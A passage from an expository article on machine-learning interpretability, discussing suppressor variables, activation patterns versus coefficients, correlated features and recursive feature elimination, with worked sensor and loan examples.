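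They also worked through a two-feature case like the sensors. Only one transformation, which replaces each feature with the part that the other features cannot predict, gave the suppressor a coefficient of zero, and it was among the least effective in the image tests. The other four mix the original features, so the transformed "noise" feature contains some of the signal and has a non-zero coefficient.

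Other recent work extends activation patterns beyond linear classifiers. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) adapts them to generalised additive models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, which fits a linear model around a single input, as LIME does, and uses nearby training data to convert its coefficients into an activation pattern. PatternLocal beat other explanation methods on the non-linear XAI-TRIS tasks. But when the shapes could appear anywhere on a correlated background, it did no better than simple edge-detection filters, which ignore the classifier.

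*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) suggests that suppressors are not the only source of misleading explanations. It reports on neural networks trained to distinguish cats from dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark; in another, half of each did; in a third, none did. Five explanation methods highlighted the watermark in test images whether or not it had been informative in training. The watermark's presence in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance the methods assigned to that area, while its relation to the class in training explained at most 3%. Linear classifiers with fixed features may behave differently, but the study shows why a highlighted feature is weak evidence of a relation to the label.

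### Should an explanation describe only the model?

In the 2021 and 2023 papers by Wilming and colleagues, a feature can be important only if it is statistically related to the label. On this view, the noise sensor cannot be important, whatever its coefficient. The opposing view is that an explanation should describe what the model does, and that relations in the data are a separate question.

One practical argument for the opposing view is that a developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know about every feature the model uses, including suppressors. Wilming and colleagues accept that a feature's influence on the model can matter for debugging. Their 2023 paper mentions a benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues whose stated purpose is mainly to help people understand how a model works internally.

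The argument is stronger for minimal explanations, because by definition they must guarantee the classifier's decision. Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the features that are both important to the model and related to the label. In the sensor example, that would keep only the mixed sensor, but a mixed reading of −1 does not guarantee the decision.

Another objection concerns the condition itself. *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that features can carry information in combination that none of them carries alone. A suppressor such as the noise sensor is unrelated to the label only when considered by itself. The noise reading alone gives no information about the signal, but once the mixed reading is known to be −1, a noise reading of −2 means that the signal is 1, and a noise reading of 0 means that it is −1.

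The critics reply that a model cannot be understood apart from the data it was trained on. In real recordings the two sensors rise and fall together, so the score does not change with the noise. Haufe and colleagues argue that such cases make it unclear what it means for a model to "use" a feature. They also note that the same coefficients would mean something different if the features were independent, since the classifier would then be adding up separate evidence instead of removing noise.

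This matters when explanations are used to test fairness. Suppose a medical marker has different normal levels in men and women, but the disease is equally common in both. A classifier that corrects for this difference needs a coefficient for sex, and some of its minimal explanations will include sex as a feature. Under a rule like Cooper and Bousdira's, which is based on whether protected features appear in explanations, the correction could count against the classifier even though it makes the diagnosis more accurate.

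Both sides can be right about the sensors because they are answering different questions. In practice, people may mistake an answer about the model for one about the data. How often this misleads them is unknown. Wilming and colleagues say the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and probably differs between fields.

### Correlated features share their coefficients

Coefficients can also mislead when every feature is informative. Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, list high correlations between features as one reason the coefficients of brain-data classifiers are hard to interpret. When two features carry nearly the same information, the data hardly determine how to divide the weight between them.

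Suppose the bank in the loan example records income twice, once from the application form and once from the tax return, and the two figures always agree. Any two coefficients that add up to 5 then give every real applicant the same score. But if a program treats the two records as independent, the original applicant's minimal explanations depend on the split:

| Coefficients of the two income records | Number of minimal explanations | Features in the smallest |
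|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 2.5 and 2.5 | 10 | 3 |
| 10 and −5 | 3 | 2 |

With an even split, savings has the largest coefficient, 4. When the two income records have coefficients of 10 and −5, the first is in every explanation and the second appears to count against the applicant. A program given the constraint that the two income figures must agree finds the same seven explanations in all three cases, because the three classifiers make the same decision for every possible applicant.

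The training method often determines how the weight is split between the two coefficients. A penalty on squared coefficients favours 2.5 and 2.5 over 5 and 0. A penalty on absolute values is the same for both splits, so the result may depend on details of the software.

If two features are similar but not identical, the data favour one split of the weight between them, but only weakly. In ordinary linear regression, a correlation of 0.9 between two features makes the variance of each estimated coefficient about 5 times as large as it would be without it. At 0.99 it is about 50 times as large. Models fitted to two random samples from the same population can then easily give the features opposite rankings, although the sum of the coefficients hardly changes and the predictions are equally accurate.

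In the 2013 simulations by Haufe and colleagues, coefficients varied much more from one dataset to the next than activation patterns did. This was partly by design, because each dataset had different noise and so a different best classifier. They also report that in practice coefficients often differ considerably between recordings of the same person in the same session, while activation patterns stay fairly stable.

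### Choosing features by their coefficients

Coefficient size can still be useful for deciding which features a classifier should keep. The best-known method is recursive feature elimination, which Guyon and colleagues introduced in 2002 to select genes for cancer classification. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier on all the features.
2. Remove the feature with the smallest squared coefficient.
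3. Retrain the classifier on the remaining features.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the desired number of features is left.

If the features are on similar scales, removing one with a small coefficient changes the scores only slightly, so the classifier should lose little accuracy. Retraining after each removal matters when features are correlated. In the loan example with an even split, each income record has a coefficient of 2.5. A bank that kept only features with coefficients above 3 would discard both records and lose all information about income. Recursive elimination could remove one of them, but after retraining the other would have a coefficient of about 5 and would be kept. Removing many features in each round saves time but again risks losing both records.

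The method also tends to keep suppressors, which is right if the aim is accuracy. The classifier is always correct with both sensors, but no classifier can be correct more than 75% of the time with the mixed sensor alone and evenly spread noise. Selecting features by activation pattern would discard the noise sensor and cause this loss of accuracy.

Treating the selected features as a finding about the world is a mistake. *A Sparse Representation-Based Algorithm for Pattern Localization in Brain Imaging Data Analysis* describes a common procedure in which researchers use the absolute coefficient to measure a feature's importance in telling two brain states apart, then keep the features above a threshold. They can set the threshold with a permutation test, which compares the coefficients with those obtained after shuffling the labels. This test guards only against coefficients that are large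 by chance, so suppressors can pass it. In simulations by Haufe and colleagues, the coefficients in the corner without signal were stable enough to have passed a significance test.

Selecting features by coefficient needs a check on new data, even when the goal is only accuracy. With thousands of genes and a few dozen patients, some small set of genes will separate the patients well by chance. If the same patients are used both to select the genes and to test the classifier, the measured accuracy will be too high, so the whole selection has to be repeated without the test patients.
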